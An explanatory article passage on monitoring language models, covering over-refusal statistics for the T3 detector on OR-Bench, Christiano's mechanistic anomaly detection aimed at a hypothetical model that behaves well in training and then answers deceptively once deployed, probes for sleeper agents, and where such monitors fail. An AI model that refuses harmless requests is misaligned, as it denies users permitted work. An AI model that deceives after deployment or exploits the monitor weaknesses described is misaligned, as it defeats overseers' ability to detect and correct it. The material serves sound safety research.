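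The tests in other languages have a similar problem. T3's AUROC was about 98% in each of 14 languages on one benchmark, and Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to a "language-agnostic geometric signature" of harm. But if the detector was trained only on English, as they say, it might flag a toxic German prompt because it is in German. Only a test with harmless German prompts could rule that out.

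OR-Bench comes closer to a fair test because its safe and toxic prompts belong to the same benchmark. It measures over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. T3's lead nearly disappeared there, with a best AUROC of 93.4%, compared with 93.1% for DuoGuard and 89.1% for Llama Guard. T3's best FPR95 was 22.2%, worse than Llama Guard's 14.8%.

Even this result doesn't show how often T3 would refuse harmless requests in use. Ganguly and colleagues refitted the detector on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so it learned to treat such borderline requests as normal. The version fitted to ordinary instructions might flag many of them. They claim a 75% reduction in over-refusals compared with traditional methods, but the FPR95 figures again appear to be shares of the 600 toxic prompts. If so, every detector refused 5% of the safe prompts, and the figures differ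 only in how many toxic prompts each detector accepted.

In the hardest test, Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate replies that people had preferred from those they had rejected in Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset. Every method scored close to 50%. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because some pairs differ by only a word and the preferred replies contain a lot of profanity. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but an appendix lists the same dataset among the sources of T3's safe prompts. An operator who wants to model safe use must therefore first check that the examples are safe.

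### The cost of checking during generation

Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, so that T3 could stop a reply partway through. It checked the text about every 20 tokens, in batches of 32 requests. Total generation time rose from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds (1.5%) for 500 prompts and from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds (6.0%) for 5,000 prompts. The overhead is low because T3 does much of its work while the graphics processor would otherwise be idle.

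They ran this test on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is smaller than at least one of T3's three encoders. They chose it because a fast model leaves the safeguard less time to run its checks. A larger model would take longer to write each token, which could make T3's relative overhead smaller, but it would also compete with T3 for the same processor. The stored set contained 1,000 safe prompts instead of 40,000, so the neighbour search needed less computation than in the accuracy tests. The experiment measured speed, not how accurately T3 judges half-finished replies.

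### Unusual reasons for an ordinary answer

Unlike T3, which looks for unusual text, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model, even if the input and output look ordinary. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model represents internally but does not report.

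In Christiano's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. The model then predicts that the diamond will still appear after some new sequence of events. It may predict this because it calculates that the diamond will stay in place, or because it calculates that a thief will replace the diamond with a fake. The predicted images are the same in both cases, so a detector that checks only the output can't tell which calculation produced them.

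The proposal is to find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why it predicts a diamond on the training data. For each new case, a detector then tests whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If f(x) is some property of the model's output on input x, the detector asks how much of the deviation

f(x) − average of f over the training data

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in training. Suppose f is the sum of two internal quantities, u and v. In training, u varies between −1 and 1 while v is always 0. An input with u = 3 and v = 0 gives an unusually large output through the usual mechanism. An input with u = 0 and v = 1 gives an output within the normal range, but through a mechanism that never operated in training. Ordinary outlier detection on the output would flag the first input, while mechanistic anomaly detection should flag the second.

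Christiano hopes the method could catch a model that behaves well in training only because it calculates that good behaviour serves some other goal. Once deployed, such a model might start giving deliberately false answers. One objection is that the model pursued the same goal throughout, so its reason never changed. Christiano replies that different mechanisms would explain why its outputs vary. In training, its policy of answering honestly stays fixed and the answers vary with what it represents as true, whereas after deployment they vary with its strategy. If a detector flagged the change, the developer could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano concedes that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or nobody may be able to supervise the model adequately on the flagged cases.

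The hardest part is finding the explanations. ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" in 2022, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. Unusual mechanisms are also not necessarily harmful. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu treated connecting mechanistic anomalies with bad behaviour as one of the core problems of the approach.

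### Experiments with "quirky" models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests a simpler version that needs no formal explanation. It assumes that unusual reasoning leaves a statistical trace in a model's activations, so existing outlier detectors might find it.

One study fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions differently depending on which character the prompt mentions. If it mentions a character like "Alice", the model should answer correctly. If it mentions one like "Bob", the model should use a faulty rule that gives the right answer only some of the time. The detector is trained only on easy Alice questions and must then distinguish Alice questions from Bob questions among harder ones.

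In the original version of these datasets, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob, so a detector could succeed by picking up the name rather than the change in reasoning. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each kind of prompt and tested only on names that the detector had not seen. In a comparison on Mistral, this made detection no easier on any dataset except modular addition, and often much harder, so the shortcut had evidently inflated the earlier scores.

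Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores. The table gives the average AUROC over these detectors and the best single result for each model.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100% | 92.1% | 100% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
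| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |

The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic for both models. On the other kinds of question, results were mixed for Mistral and close to chance on average for Llama. The best results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because an operator would have to choose a detector before knowing which one works. The population result for Llama is hard to interpret, since the correct answer was always "true" in the easy Alice questions and never "true" in the hard ones. The failure on sentiment is clearer, because the average detector did no better than guessing even though the models had learned to behave quite differently for the two kinds of character.

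The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 82% for Mistral and 74% for Llama across the datasets. A detector that also had access to unlabelled test examples reached 94% and 79%. This second setting suits a developer who can tolerate some failures and learn from them, but not one who must catch the first failure.

The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree. This suggests that the detectors responded to something other than a wrong output, as the proposal requires. It also means that many of their alarms would be for correct answers.

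Using several detectors at once may add little. Across datasets and layers, scores from the Mahalanobis distance and another activation-based detector correlated at 0.97. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affects the answer correlated less, at 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results.

Johnston and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. They adapted the idea from Anthropic researchers, who in 2024 had used probes to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave in certain conditions. Johnston and colleagues trained their probe to separate true statements from common misconceptions. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 64%, and they report that it worked much worse than the original probes. Faulty rules of thumb may affect a model's activations differently from deliberate deception.

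They conclude that such methods might be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but are not ready for high-stakes use. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had found that unusual requests were easier to detect with larger models. Two models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

### Monitors for known kinds of harm

The safety products that Ganguly and colleagues compare are mostly classifiers of predefined harms, not anomaly detectors. DuoGuard estimates a probability for each of 12 kinds of harm. Llama Guard labels text as safe or unsafe and can name the category. The commercial services from Perspective and OpenAI also classify known harms. The comparison covers tools that a developer can buy or download, so it doesn't establish which monitors the largest AI companies run on their own chatbots.

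Other monitors evaluate a prompt together with the model's reply. PolyGuard lists the policies the exchange violates, and MD-Judge gives it a category and a severity from one to five. Both could flag a harmless-looking prompt that led to a harmful reply, but they compare the exchange with a written list of harms. Probes on activations resemble mechanistic anomaly detection because they use the model's internal state. However, the misconception probe was trained on labelled examples of its target, so it too detected a known category.

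Developers have practical reasons to prefer known categories. An alarm labelled with a category and severity helps a reviewer decide what to do, while a low typicality score means only that the text is unusual. A developer can also set a strict threshold for weapons and a looser one for insults. People use a general-purpose assistant for many purposes, so many unusual requests are legitimate. When a harmful request is in plain language, as in several of the sets where T3 did badly, labelled examples provide information that a collection of safe prompts lacks.

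Computing time is a weaker reason against T3, which is fairly fast. In a test on finished replies, it took 60 to 156 milliseconds per batch, compared with 41 to 108 milliseconds for DuoGuard, more than a second for MD-Judge, and up to 2.7 seconds for Llama Guard. The main argument for T3 is that a list of known harms can't include those nobody has thought of. Ganguly and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, with a typicality check to catch distant outliers and a reasoning model to judge requests near the boundary, where the user's intent matters.
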